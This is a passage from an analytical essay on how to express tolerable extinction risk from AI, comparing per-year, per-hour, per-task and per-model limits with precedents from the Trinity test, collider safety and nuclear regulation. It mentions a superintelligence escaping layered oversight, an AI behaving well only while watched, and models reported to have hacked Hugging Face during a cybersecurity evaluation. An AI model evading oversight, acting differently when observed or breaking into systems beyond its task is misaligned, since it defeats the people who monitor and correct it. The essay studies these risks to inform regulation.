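These three figures reflect very nearly the same attitude to extinction. At a discount rate of 3%, a loss 50 years away counts for about 22% of the same loss today. Dividing 0.28% by 0.22 gives about 1.3%, close to the tolerance for the delayed risk. For the planner, a small yearly risk that goes on forever reduces all future welfare by a share roughly equal to that risk divided by the discount rate. Multiplying 0.28% by 3% gives 0.0084% per year, which is close to the third figure. A 3% discount rate is equivalent here to a time horizon of about 33 years.

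The choice of discount rate therefore matters much more for a yearly limit than for a one-off limit. With growth at 20%, cutting the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% lowers the acceptable immediate risk to about a third of its earlier value, from 0.25% to 0.08%. The same cut lowers the acceptable yearly rate to about a fiftieth of its earlier value, from 0.008% to 0.00015%. Two people who roughly agree about a single gamble can therefore disagree widely about a yearly limit, only because one of them cares more about the distant future.

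I wouldn't take the levels themselves as a guide to what is acceptable. With the first planner's other settings unchanged, a somewhat less risk-averse planner would accept a 45% chance of immediate extinction, while a somewhat more risk-averse one would accept about one in 87,000. The model can still be used to translate between a one-off, a delayed and a continuing risk, but doing so requires a view on how much the future counts.

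### The Trinity test

Scientists have occasionally had to say what chance of ending the world they would accept. The best-known example is Arthur Compton, a physicist who led one of the main laboratories of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. Some of the project's scientists had worried that the first explosion would set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everything on Earth. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton had told her he wouldn't have gone ahead if the chance had been more than about three in a million. He said calculation had put it slightly lower.

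AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* converts this limit into expected deaths. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, and three in a million of them is roughly 7,000, not counting anyone born since.

The number probably never came from a calculation. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Kent (2003) found no probability in the analysis by the project's scientists, nor anything from which to derive one. The scientists had argued from known physics that the reaction couldn't sustain itself. Hans Bethe, who had led the project's theoretical division, said in 1976 that ignition was impossible. In 2000 he told Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

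But Compton lived for three years after Buck's article appeared and, as far as Kent knows, never corrected it. Kent infers that three in a million really was about the most risk Compton could accept. The figure is therefore decent evidence of Compton's limit, though it is no evidence of how dangerous the Trinity test was.

Compton's limit of three in a million applied to one decision, whether to go ahead. It can't be compared with Russell's yearly limit of one in 100 million until someone chooses a period. Counted in a single year, it is 300 times Russell's limit. Spread over a 70-year lifetime, it is only about four times Russell's limit. A limit for one decision also depends on what the decision is for. Compton had a possible Nazi victory in mind when he spoke to Buck, but Germany had surrendered before the test in July 1945.

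If the limit of three in a million had applied to each explosion, it would have permitted far more risk, about 0.6% in total over the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests that governments have carried out since. But adding up the risks would be a mistake here, because a bomb of a given size either can set fire to the atmosphere or it can't. The probability described people's uncertainty about which was true, and the first explosion removed most of that uncertainty by settling the question for similar bombs.

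The physicist Max Tegmark and his co-authors named a measure of AI risk after this episode. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), they study arrangements in which a weaker AI supervises a stronger one, which may in turn supervise a still stronger one. The Compton constant is the probability that such an arrangement fails and a superintelligent AI escapes human control. Its unit is one instance of the arrangement. It isn't a yearly rate, and the harm is loss of control, which is wider than extinction. (They give Compton's own figure as three in 100,000, ten times what Buck reported.)

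To get from one instance to a stretch of time, they need a second quantity, τ. They call it the risk frequency, but in their formula it acts as the time between one instance and the next. The chance of still being in control after a time t is:

P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

where p is the Compton constant. Take p to be one in 1,000. If an instance occurs every ten years, the chance of losing control within 70 years is 0.7%. If one occurs every year it is 6.8%, and if one occurs every week it is 97%. The formula assumes that every instance carries the same risk and that the instances are independent. Tegmark and his co-authors suggest that good policy could make τ much longer, which would reduce the total risk without making any single instance safer. A published Compton constant is therefore only half of what one needs to know to check a yearly limit.

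### The particle collider

Half a century after the Trinity test, physicists had to answer a similar worry about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. Some people feared that the collisions would create a negatively charged "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that could turn everything it touched into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth.

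In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) used the rate of supernovae to put an upper limit on the chance of a dangerous strangelet. Heavy nuclei also collide in space. If those collisions made dangerous strangelets, some would end up inside newly forming stars and destroy them in explosions rather like supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years, so Dar and colleagues concluded that the chance of a dangerous strangelet is below one in 10^19 per collision.

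RHIC was going to produce about 20 billion collisions a year, so the same bound is one in 500 million per year, or one in 50 million over the machine's planned ten years of operation. Dar and colleagues inverted the yearly figure and wrote that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years".

Kent pointed out that this was wrong. If the true risk were equal to the bound, the expected number of catastrophes over 500 million years would be one, and the probability of at least one would be 63%. The bound shows only that a disaster would be unlikely early in a run of that length.

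Brookhaven's own review made a similar slip. According to Kent, its first version described the risk found by Dar and colleagues as 100 million times smaller than safety required. By that standard, an acceptable risk would be one in five per year, and the Earth would be expected to last about five years. The reviewers dropped the remark after Kent criticised it. In the revised version, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues state clearly that their probability is for a single dangerous event over the whole life of the machine, which they take to be ten years and about 200 billion collisions. They decline to say how high that probability could acceptably be.

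Kent multiplied the ten-year bound by a world population of six billion and got 120 expected deaths. In his view, the government would never have approved RHIC if the experiment had been certain to kill 120 people, so a risk as high as the bound wasn't acceptable either. De Rújula called this multiplication "absurd", and it is somewhat odd, since no possible outcome of the experiment involves 120 deaths. Kent's reasonable answer is that people usually think a small chance of a huge loss is at least as bad as a certain loss of the same average size, which is why they buy insurance. If they feel that way about lives too, they would consider the risk at least as bad as 120 certain deaths.

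The choice of period affects how large the risk sounds. The 120 deaths over the whole run equal 12 per year, or less than a billionth of a death per collision. Kent used the whole run, and I think he was right, because nobody was ever asked to approve collisions one at a time.

Kent derived a limit of his own from British rules on nuclear waste. As he reads them, a disposal site may pose at most a one-in-a-million risk per year of killing about five people. For an event that would kill the whole world population, the same expected number of deaths gives a limit of one in 10^15 per year, and he thought the acceptable risk was well below that. If one also counts the people who could live over the next billion years, which he puts very roughly at 10^17, the limit falls to one in 10^22 per year.

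The bound from Dar and colleagues is two million times higher than the less strict of these limits. Over a billion years, Kent's limit of one in 10^15 per year adds up to only one in a million, much less than Russell's limit would allow. However, the British rule Kent started from applies to each waste site separately, so his limit is per year and per experiment.

The collider dispute is less alarming than it looks, because the figures were upper bounds rather than estimates, and the true risk may well have been zero. Jaffe and colleagues also thought that established physics ruled out the danger even without evidence from the Moon or the stars. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI, so a developer required to meet a target of one in 10^15 would have no way to do so.

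### Whether surviving a risk refills the budget

A limit on the total risk over some period works like a budget. People allow themselves a certain chance of extinction, and every risky act uses up part of it. (One suggestion is that they could trade parts of the budget, as companies trade permits for carbon emissions.) But it isn't obvious what should happen to the budget when people take a risk and survive.

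On one view, a risk should stop counting against a person's lifetime allowance once she has survived it. Someone who drives to the cinema on Friday accepts a small chance of dying on the road. By Saturday she is safely home, and the chance that Friday's drive will kill her is zero. She has as much of her life ahead of her as if she had stayed in. If the drive still counted against her allowance, she might one day have to turn down a trip that was well worth the risk.

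On the other view, the risk she has already taken still counts against the budget. The budget is the share of possible futures, as seen from the start, that people are willing to lose. Coming home safely shows that she is in one of the good futures, but doesn't change how many bad ones she accepted. Also, only survivors check what is left in the budget, so if survival refilled it, they would always find it full.

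Repeated Russian roulette is a test of both views. The revolver has six chambers and one bullet, and the player spins the cylinder before every pull. The first view is right that a player who has survived six pulls has the same one-in-six chance of dying on the seventh as she had on the first. But a player who plans to pull the trigger seven times starts with a 72% chance of dying, and she can't lower it by telling herself that each pull won't matter once she has survived it.

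Suppose a Russian roulette player has a risk budget of one in six. If the budget resets each time she survives, she may pull the trigger once a day for as long as she lives, with a 28% chance of surviving the first week. If it doesn't reset, she may pull the trigger only once in her life. So the budget limits her total risk only if it doesn't reset; otherwise it limits just the risk of each pull.

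Supporters of refilling also object to the arithmetic. Seven pulls at one in six each would use up seven-sixths of all possible futures, which is impossible, while the same seven pulls treated as one event use up 72%. The objection is correct but easy to meet. The difference is negligible for small risks, and large ones can be handled by counting each risk p as −ln(1 − p) instead of p. Each pull then counts as 0.182 and seven add up to 1.276, which corresponds to the same 72% however the pulls are grouped.

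A harder problem is that a budget that never refills makes the past matter in strange ways. Two people may have the same health, prospects and opportunity, yet only one would be allowed to take it, because the other took a gamble years ago. An exhausted budget could also forbid something that would make everyone safer. If humanity had used up its allowance, it couldn't take a one-in-a-million risk to remove a one-in-1,000 danger. A sensible budget would have to count the change in total risk, which in that case is a large reduction.

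Refilling has a worse problem, because weighing the costs and benefits afresh each time, as its supporters recommend, can lead the player to keep pulling until she is almost certainly dead. Suppose every pull she survives makes the rest of her life 1.3 times as good. Five-sixths of 1.3 is about 1.08, so each pull raises the expected value of her future by 8%, and she should always take another. After 100 pulls the expected value has grown about 3,000-fold, but nearly all of it lies in the one-in-83-million chance that she is still alive. Most people would say something had gone wrong well before then. If there were a ceiling on how good her life could get, she would stop in time, because the gains would eventually become too small to justify a one-in-six risk. The risk-averse planner in Growiec and Prettner's model has such a ceiling and accepts very little risk.

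Surviving a pull can also be evidence that the gun isn't loaded. Suppose the player thinks there is an even chance that it isn't loaded at all. Her first pull then carries a risk of one in 12, or about 8%. After ten safe pulls, the chance that the gun is loaded has fallen to about 14%, and the risk of the next pull to 2.3%. The Trinity test was an extreme case, since one pull was enough to show that the gun was empty. The evidence is weaker for AI, because a new and more capable model may be a different gun. If ten models did no harm, that is some evidence that the eleventh is safe, but it is weaker evidence if the eleventh can do things that none of the others could.

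I think risk already taken should count against a limit on extinction risk until the limit's stated period ends. If governments decide that AI may pose a total risk of one in a million between 2030 and 2100, but restore the full amount after each safe decade, they have permitted seven in a million. When the period ends, the people then alive can set a new limit for the risks ahead of them, and they have no reason to deduct past risks from it.

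## Per deployment hour when one model runs as many copies

An hourly limit is attractive for AI because aviation already has one and because the total risk it allows scales with use. A model that runs twice as long is allowed twice the risk. Each hour without a disaster also adds a little evidence that the hourly risk is low.

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, cite the FAA's limit of one in a billion per flight hour as an example of the explicit tolerance that AI lacks. They convert it to one catastrophe per 114,155 plane-years, where a plane-year is one plane flying continuously for a year. They treat it as a limit on all catastrophic accidents, though the FAA applies it to each failure condition separately. They want regulators to set a tolerance for the total risk that society accepts from AI systems, preferably per unit of time. A limit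 per plane-year has to be multiplied by the number of planes to give a total, and with AI it isn't obvious what to count as a plane.

### Which hour counts

A single system that runs all year at a risk of one in a billion per hour has an annual risk of about 8.8 × 10^-6 (8,760 hours × 10^-9), or about one in 114,000. That is nearly 900 times Russell's limit, but it adds up to only 0.06% over a 70-year lifetime.

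Large developers run far more than one copy of a model. In August 2026 Anthropic had "approximately 30,000 AI agents" at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to International Business Times' *Claude Is Helping Build Its Own Successor* (2026). (An agent is an AI that carries out a job of many steps, such as writing and testing a program.) The count comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published that September. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives it as "over 30,000". The count excludes all use by Anthropic's customers, and the agents may not all run on the same model, so it is only a rough guide to how many copies of one model a developer might run.

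In the reference case, each model runs as 30,000 copies, for a total of about 263 million copy-hours a year. At a risk of one in a billion per copy-hour, the expected number of extinctions from one model is 0.26 a year, and the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.26), or about 23%. The 23% figure assumes that copies fail independently, but copies of the same model may well not. For all 20 models, the expected number is 5.3 a year, or one about every ten weeks on average.

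| Hours counted | Expected extinctions per year | Probability within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Model-hours, one model | 0.0000088 | 1 in 114,000 |
| Model-hours, all 20 models | 0.00018 | 1 in 5,700 |
| Copy-hours, one model | 0.26 | 23% |
| Copy-hours, all 20 models | 5.3 | 99.5% |

Nobody would knowingly propose either of the last two rows as a safety standard, but the copy-hour corresponds more closely to the flight hour than the model-hour does. Aviation counts the hours of each airplane, and a copy is like one airplane. A model is like a type of airplane, so counting model-hours is like counting all the Boeing 737s in the air at a given moment as a single airplane.

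Model-hours give more sensible totals, but the allowed risk is then the same whether a model runs as one copy or a million. For a model in service all year, one in a billion per model-hour is the same as one in 114,000 per model per year, so expressing the target in hours adds nothing.

A regulator could instead keep the copy-hour as the unit and lower the limit. To hold the reference case to Russell's worldwide limit of one in 100 million per year, the limit per copy-hour would have to be about 1.9 × 10^-18, roughly 500 million times stricter than aviation's. This limit would match Russell's only at 5.3 billion copy-hours a year. If developers ran ten times as many copies, it would permit ten times the risk that Russell allows.

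The copy-hour is less well defined than the flight hour. AI companies have begun to count something like it, but in different ways. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. OpenAI counts in eight-hour agent-workdays and had reached 3.1 for each researcher's workday by mid-August, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. Anyone who set a limit per copy-hour would have to decide whether an agent waiting for a reply counts as running, and whether the helpers it starts count separately.

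The risk that a per-hour target allows also depends on how fast the model runs. If better chips let a model do an hour's work in 30 minutes, the copy-hours for that work fall by half and so does the allowed risk, though the work is just as dangerous as before. Aviation mostly avoids this problem because airliners have cruised at about the same speed since the 1960s.

### Why the hour works for airplanes

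A passenger on a ten-hour flight faces the risk of ten hours of flying. If airlines double the number of flights, they should expect twice as many crashes, but her own risk stays the same because a crash elsewhere doesn't damage her airplane. An hourly limit therefore protects each passenger even if nobody limits the number of flights.

A limit on risk per deployment hour can't protect people from extinction the way a limit per flight hour protects airline passengers, because every copy puts everyone at risk. In the reference case, 600,000 copies are running at any moment, so each person is like a passenger on 600,000 airplanes at once. Each copy that a developer adds raises everyone's risk, including that of people who never use AI.

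Most of the danger in a flight hour also falls on passengers, who accept it to get somewhere and could stay at home, although people under the flight path are an exception. When a copy spends an hour writing software for a company, the benefit goes mainly to the company and its customers, while any risk of extinction falls on eight billion people. Some copy-hours could benefit nearly everyone, for instance by leading to a cure for a common disease. That is a good reason to give such work a larger share of a fixed total of allowed risk, but it doesn't justify a total that grows with every hour anyone pays for.

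Finally, AI use can grow much faster than flying, which needs new airplanes, crews and airports to grow. The Free Press Journal reports that by mid-August the typical research employee at OpenAI was using agents 124 times as much as in December, measured by output. If copy-hours grew in proportion, a limit per copy-hour would have permitted 124 times as much risk from that work in mid-August as in December.

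### Limits per task

Another option is to convert the hourly figure into a limit per task. An unsigned web page about delegating work to AI, *Cross-Domain Benchmarks*, does this for a task of about 30 seconds. It doesn't start from the FAA's limit of one in a billion. It starts from the accident record, which it puts at about 0.2 fatal accidents per million flights. With an average flight of two hours, that is one in 10 million per flight hour. The conversion is then:

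10^-7 per hour × 30 seconds / 3,600 seconds ≈ 8 × 10^-10 per task

The page rounds this to one in a billion per task, which resembles the FAA's limit only by coincidence. Starting from the FAA's limit would give eight in a trillion per task, which is 100 times stricter.

The page is about critical failures in general, not extinction. For extinction, a limit per task fails in the same way as a limit per copy-hour. A copy that does 30-second tasks back to back completes 120 an hour, so the limit amounts to a one in 10 million chance per copy-hour. The limit would permit an expected 26 extinctions a year for a model running as 30,000 copies.

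Even the page's own comparison switches units. It first estimates that AI fails critically in about one task in 10,000, and concludes that AI is about 100,000 times worse than aviation. A later table treats the same one in 10,000 as a rate per hour, and lists AI as only 1,000 times worse. At 120 tasks an hour, the two failure rates differ by a factor of 120, which, after rounding, accounts for the hundredfold difference between the conclusions.

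Thirty seconds is also only one possible task length. The median work step in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, takes around 45 seconds, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic reports that by early January 2026 the longest 0.1% of steps ran for more than 45 minutes, 90 times as long as the 30-second task. If every task had the same allowance, a developer could split a 45-minute job into 90 short tasks and claim 90 times the allowance. A regulator could prevent this by making each task's allowance proportional to its length, but that would again be an hourly limit.

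The same numerical limit permits more total risk when it applies to a smaller unit. Anthropic screens every action its internal agents take before they carry it out, which involved more than a billion decisions in August, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI*. A limit of one in a billion per decision would have permitted at least one expected extinction that month from a single company's internal work.

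A limit per task makes more sense for harms that come from one particular answer, such as instructions for making a poison. Developers can test how often the model gives that answer when asked, much as engineers test how often a shutdown system fails on demand. But loss of control doesn't have to come from any single task.

### Risk without deployment

If deployment means offering a model to customers, a limit per deployment hour doesn't cover anything that happens before release. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that this happened during a cybersecurity evaluation. The models were not serving customers, so none of that time would count as deployment hours.

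Internal use is a substantial exception. The 30,000 agents at Anthropic were all doing the company's own research and engineering, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. An AI that helps build its successor may be more dangerous than the same AI answering customers' questions, because its mistakes could carry over into the next model.

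Dividing by deployment hours can make a dangerous training run look safe. Suppose that training a model carries a one-in-1,000 chance of extinction, and that the finished model then serves customers for a year as 30,000 copies with no further risk. Averaged over that year's 263 million copy-hours, the risk is about four in a trillion per hour, roughly 260 times below aviation's limit. A second year of service would halve the average, even though all the risk came during training.

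A regulator could count every hour, including those in training and testing. This would cover most internal use, which the companies already track. It would work less well for training, where the danger may be concentrated in a few moments, such as the first time a new model gets access to the internet. The regulator could treat such a moment as the FAA treats landing faults and require it to meet the one-in-a-billion limit by itself, however long the model ran afterwards. But nobody can count the hours of a model that has escaped or that thieves have copied, since it may be running on computers its developer doesn't know about.

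### What hours without a disaster can show

The best argument for using hours is that developers can replace guesses with evidence, which accumulates quickly when many copies run at once. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. So n hours without a failure give 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

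A developer therefore needs about three billion hours without a failure to support a rate of one in a billion per hour. A single copy would take 342,000 years to run that long. A model running as 30,000 copies would take a little over 11 years, and the 20 models of the reference case would together take about seven months.

This is a great advantage for failures that people can survive. Suppose a regulator wants evidence that agents delete a customer's data less than once in a million hours. The evidence requires three million hours without such a failure, which 30,000 copies can accumulate in 100 hours, or about four days.

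For extinction, this advantage disappears because more copies bring more evidence about each copy-hour but also add proportionally to the copy-hours people must survive each year. After 11.4 years without a disaster, the developer with 30,000 copies can say that the rate is below one in a billion per copy-hour, but the copies together may still have a rate of up to 0.26 a year, which is a 23% chance of extinction in the next year. Dividing three by 11.4 years gives the same bound, whatever the number of copies. To support Russell's limit of one in 100 million per year from a disaster-free record alone, humanity would need to survive for 300 million years.

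The test would also be intolerably dangerous. If the true rate were one in a billion per copy-hour, the three billion copy-hours of testing needed to support that figure would have a 95% chance of killing everyone.

Engineers met the same difficulty with flight software, although there the stakes were lower. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that no practical amount of testing could establish failure rates as low as aviation demands. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed how little a clean record proves by itself. For someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate, the chance that a system with t hours of failure-free running will survive another s hours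 is:

t / (t + s)

Based only on its record, a system that has run for ten years without failing has an even chance of running for another ten, and a one-in-eight chance of running for another 70. A particular system may be more reliable than that, but any confidence in that has to come from something else, such as an understanding of how the system works.

Hours are better used to count lesser failures that might come before a disaster. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's screening blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August. With a billion decisions, that is roughly 21,000 blocked actions in some 22 million agent-hours, or about one per 1,000 agent-hours. A developer could track that rate monthly and investigate if it rose. But some of the blocked actions were probably harmless, and the rate leaves out any harmful ones that got through. Calculating a probability of extinction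 from such a rate would also require an estimate of how often this kind of failure leads to everyone's death, which no number of hours can provide.

### Whether old hours count for a new model

The rule of three also assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same. That assumption failed for the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its guidance software included code that had worked well on the smaller Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 picked up sideways speed faster, and Ariane 4's successful flights had not tested the code at those speeds. One of the numbers grew too large for the space the code gave it, and the rocket was destroyed about 40 seconds into its first flight.

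In the reference case, developers replace every model after a year. By then a model has run for 263 million copy-hours, about 9% of the three billion needed to show that it meets the target. A clean record over that time supports an upper limit on the risk of about 11 in a billion per copy-hour, 11 times the target. Reaching three billion hours would therefore take more than 11 successive models, and the earlier models' hours would be evidence about the latest one only if it resembled them in every way that matters for extinction.

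That is hard to believe while capabilities are changing so fast. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. On benchmarks (standard tests of ability), the company seemed to have made as much progress in one year as in the two years from October 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, so it is also becoming harder to tell whether a new model is similar enough to an old one for the old one's hours to count. A model that can't escape human control will have a clean record for that reason alone, so its hours are no evidence about a successor that can.

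Even for the same model, hours of safe operation in one job may not be evidence of safety in another. For example, giving a chatbot control of laboratory equipment changes what its mistakes can do, so the hours it spent chatting don't show how safe it is in the new job. The problem would be worse with an AI that behaves well only while it is weak or under observation, because its hours without incident wouldn't show how it behaves once it has an opportunity to do otherwise.

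Levy and Perl (2026) make these conditions explicit in *Bounding the Black Box*, a paper on certification. They propose that an authority first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs to which it applies. Testers then sample inputs from that range and calculate an upper bound on how often the system fails. One of their tools makes many small random changes to an input, such as a camera image, and estimates how often such changes would turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The resulting certificate holds only for the stated range of inputs, and its reliability depends on the quality of the sampling.

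Levy and Perl developed the framework for failures such as an automatic braking system misreading an image, and they exclude deliberate attacks. They also cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and answering harmful requests in 5% to 20% of cases after minor syntax changes. If a change that small can alter a model's behaviour, a certificate for one set of prompts is weak evidence about another.

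Their method can't reach aviation's number for a broad range of inputs either. It limits the sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula in which the number of samples grows with the square of the precision. Testers would need more than 10^18 sampled inputs to bring the error down to one in a billion at 95% confidence. The result would be a probability per input, so a regulator with an hourly limit would still need to know how many inputs the system handles in an hour.

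## Per model or per developer

Most people outside the AI companies think about AI in terms of models, such as GPT-5, and the companies that release them, rather than in copy-hours. Laws and company safety policies also use these units, because testers can examine a model before its release and a regulator can fine a company. But neither is easy to count. A developer can change how many models it has by changing what it calls a model, and the number of developers changes whenever somebody founds, buys or breaks up a company.

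### What counts as one model

One long training run can lead to one model or a few dozen, depending on who is counting. During the run, the developer saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, each of which could run by itself. Afterwards, the developer usually fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on narrower material. It may produce one version for coding, another for hospitals and a smaller one that costs less to run, and then connect them to tools such as a web browser. The product customers see may contain several versions and a program that chooses which one answers.

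Some of these differences hardly affect the risk, such as the difference between a finished model and a checkpoint saved an hour before the end of training. Others matter a great deal. Campos and colleagues note that new prompts and tools can significantly change what a model can do without further training. A count of trained models would include such a model only once, even if one version can act on the internet and another cannot.

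Other companies also alter models after release. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found little practical guidance on where one system ends and the next begins when companies fine-tune a model for a new use or combine it with other suppliers' parts. There is also no standard way to list which systems depend on which.

Lawmakers have had to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 treat a model as the same model through everything its developer does to it after the start of its large initial training run. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law on the most advanced models, counts the computing power used for both original training and fine-tuning when defining which models are large enough to be covered. But it requires a new public report when a developer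 releases a substantially modified version.

If "model" is defined broadly, a developer may rely on safety evidence from an early version for a later one that can do far more. Aviation has had this problem with the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA approved as an amendment to its 1967 approval of the original 737. But a regulator can use different definitions for risk allowances and for testing, so that everything from one training run shares a single allowance while each substantial change still requires new tests.

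### Two small releases get two allowances

Suppose a regulator allows each model a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. A developer builds a model that is good at both hacking and AI research, and estimates its risk at two in a million, half from each skill. The regulator rejects it, so the developer makes two versions, one that can't do AI research and one that can't hack. Each passes with a risk of one in a million, but once both are in use, the total risk is still two in a million.

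The real risk could be higher than that. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that people can misuse a combination of models in ways that no single model would allow. In the example, one version could plan a better AI and the other could break into the computers needed to run it.

Developers can also split a release over time. In the reference case, each developer replaces its four models once a year. If it replaced them every six months with smaller improvements, the industry would go through 40 models a year instead of 20, and a limit per model would allow twice as much total risk. Developers could do this without trying to evade the limit. Frequent small updates may be good engineering, since they make it easier to find out which change caused a fault.

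Some developers probably would cheat. Ziosi and colleagues warn that when a scheme sorts AI systems into categories, companies may exploit the definitions to avoid the stricter categories. A regulator could respond by giving one allowance to all models that share a training run. That would cover the hacking example, but not a developer that trains a second model from scratch on the answers of the first. The second model might inherit most of the first one's abilities, and perhaps its faults.

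Testing each model still makes sense because developers decide separately whether to release each one, and at that point they have new evidence and can still stop. The weakness of giving each model its own risk allowance is that the total allowed risk then depends on how many models developers release.

### One in 10,000 for each new GPT

In an online discussion about pausing AI, one participant proposed accepting about a one in 10,000 chance of extinction from each new GPT, OpenAI's main series of models, in return for the benefits of AI. They guessed that GPT-5 carried about that much risk, and they would have been content to release it and then pause.

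A single release with a one in 10,000 chance of causing extinction, followed by a pause, carries a limited risk. Applied to every model in the reference case, which has 20 releases a year, the same target allows a 0.2% chance of extinction per year and about 13% over 70 years.

"Each new GPT" could also mean each new generation. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, almost two and a half years later. If five developers each released a generation every two and a half years, they would release 140 in 70 years, and the total risk would be 1.4%. But between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI also released GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and o3, among others. Some of these could do things that GPT-4 couldn't, so there seems to be little reason to exclude them.

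Another participant called the proposal "wild", because one in 10,000 of eight billion people is 800,000 expected deaths per release. At 20 releases a year, that would be 16 million a year, about a quarter of current annual deaths from all causes. A third participant replied that any comparison between extinction risks involves numbers that large, and that the proposal relied on such a comparison, since AI might reduce other dangers.

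That reply is fair, but the comparison depends on how many releases it takes to get the benefit. The proposer had cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century, which are about one in 1,000 from nuclear war and one in 30 from engineered pandemics. If AI eliminated the nuclear risk, the added risk from ten releases would cancel the benefit, and the reference case has ten releases every six months. Eliminating the pandemic risk would offset about 333 releases, or nearly 17 years' worth. The proposer partly acknowledged this problem, conceding that several more GPTs might be needed and that the risks and benefits would then start to even out. AI might also increase the other dangers before it reduced them.

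Another objection was that 800,000 is too low, because a system with some chance of killing everyone presumably has a larger chance of killing fewer people. One participant used a curve that describes deaths in wars to estimate 68 million expected deaths per release. The general point is right, but the estimate must be wrong, because the same curve implies that every release is certain to kill at least 25 million people.

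### One reactor or the whole site

Nuclear regulators have had to choose between a limit for each reactor and a limit for all the reactors on a site. Nuclear Engineering International reports that safety analyses may have treated reactors on a shared site as entirely separate. With two or three reactors, that understates the site's total risk by at most a factor of two or three. Small modular reactors could make the difference much larger, because an operator can install them in groups and add more over time.

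In June 2003 the NRC's commissioners asked their staff for options on how to account for the combined risk from several reactors in modular designs, according to NRC records. Two years later, in the paper SECY-05-0130, the staff proposed that all the new reactors on a site should together meet the health goals for people living nearby. Existing reactors on the site wouldn't count, even if their risk was already above the level set by the goals.

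The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety wasn't satisfied. In *Report on Two Policy Issues Related to New Plant Licensing*, its chairman, Wallis (2005), wrote that the goals protect people who live near a site, so the logical approach is to add up the risk from every reactor there.

The committee agreed less about the limits on accidents themselves. Most members leaned towards limiting core damage in new designs to one in 100,000 per year, a tenth of the older objective of one in 10,000 for a single reactor. But one proposed design, the Pebble Bed Modular Reactor, came as a package of eight modules. Some members wanted to apply the limit to the whole package, which would allow each module an average of one in 800,000. Others wanted to apply it to each module, which would allow the package about one in 12,500 and lose most of the tenfold improvement over the older objective.

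The members who preferred the package argued that the modules could affect one another, so an analysis of one module alone might mean little. The other side reasonably answered that a small module contains less radioactive material, and if it is small enough, even a bad accident can't release very much. Eight small modules may therefore be better than one large reactor, even though they create more chances of an accident.

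That answer doesn't apply to extinction. A small AI model may be less likely than a large one to cause a catastrophe, but if it does cause extinction, just as many people die. Everyone on Earth is exposed to the risk from every model, so the committee's reasoning about sites would require adding up the risk from all of them.

The committee also had to decide how to treat old reactors. Wallis wrote that a site already above the health goals shouldn't receive a new reactor, but that old sites could continue as they were if no new reactor was planned. Two members, Dana Powers and John Sieber, dissented. They found it remarkable that their colleagues would tolerate any number of old reactors on a site, but not one old reactor next to a newer, safer one. They feared that the rule would keep out designs that could make nuclear power safer. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by letting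 risky older models stay in service and refusing a safer replacement because the limit had already been reached.

The question stayed open for years, and NRC (2007) still listed the combined risk from several reactors among the issues on which staff had yet to make a recommendation to the commissioners. In a decision quoted by NRC staff, the commissioners later reaffirmed that the existing goals and measures were sufficient for new plants. According to a later NRC document, staff reviewers do check that anyone applying to build several modules has looked systematically for accidents that could damage more than one. The industry's own definition of a module suggests counting modules separately. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI 2026) considers a module, as it defines the term, not fundamentally different from an ordinary reactor unit, though it warns that one hazard can strike several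 modules.

Splitting a plant into smaller units had already caused trouble in nuclear insurance. Some American requirements apply to reactors that each produce at least 100 megawatts of electricity. NRC staff noticed that a plant could exceed 100 megawatts in total even if each of its modules stayed below the threshold. For example, twelve 50-megawatt modules would escape requirements that cover a single 600-megawatt reactor.

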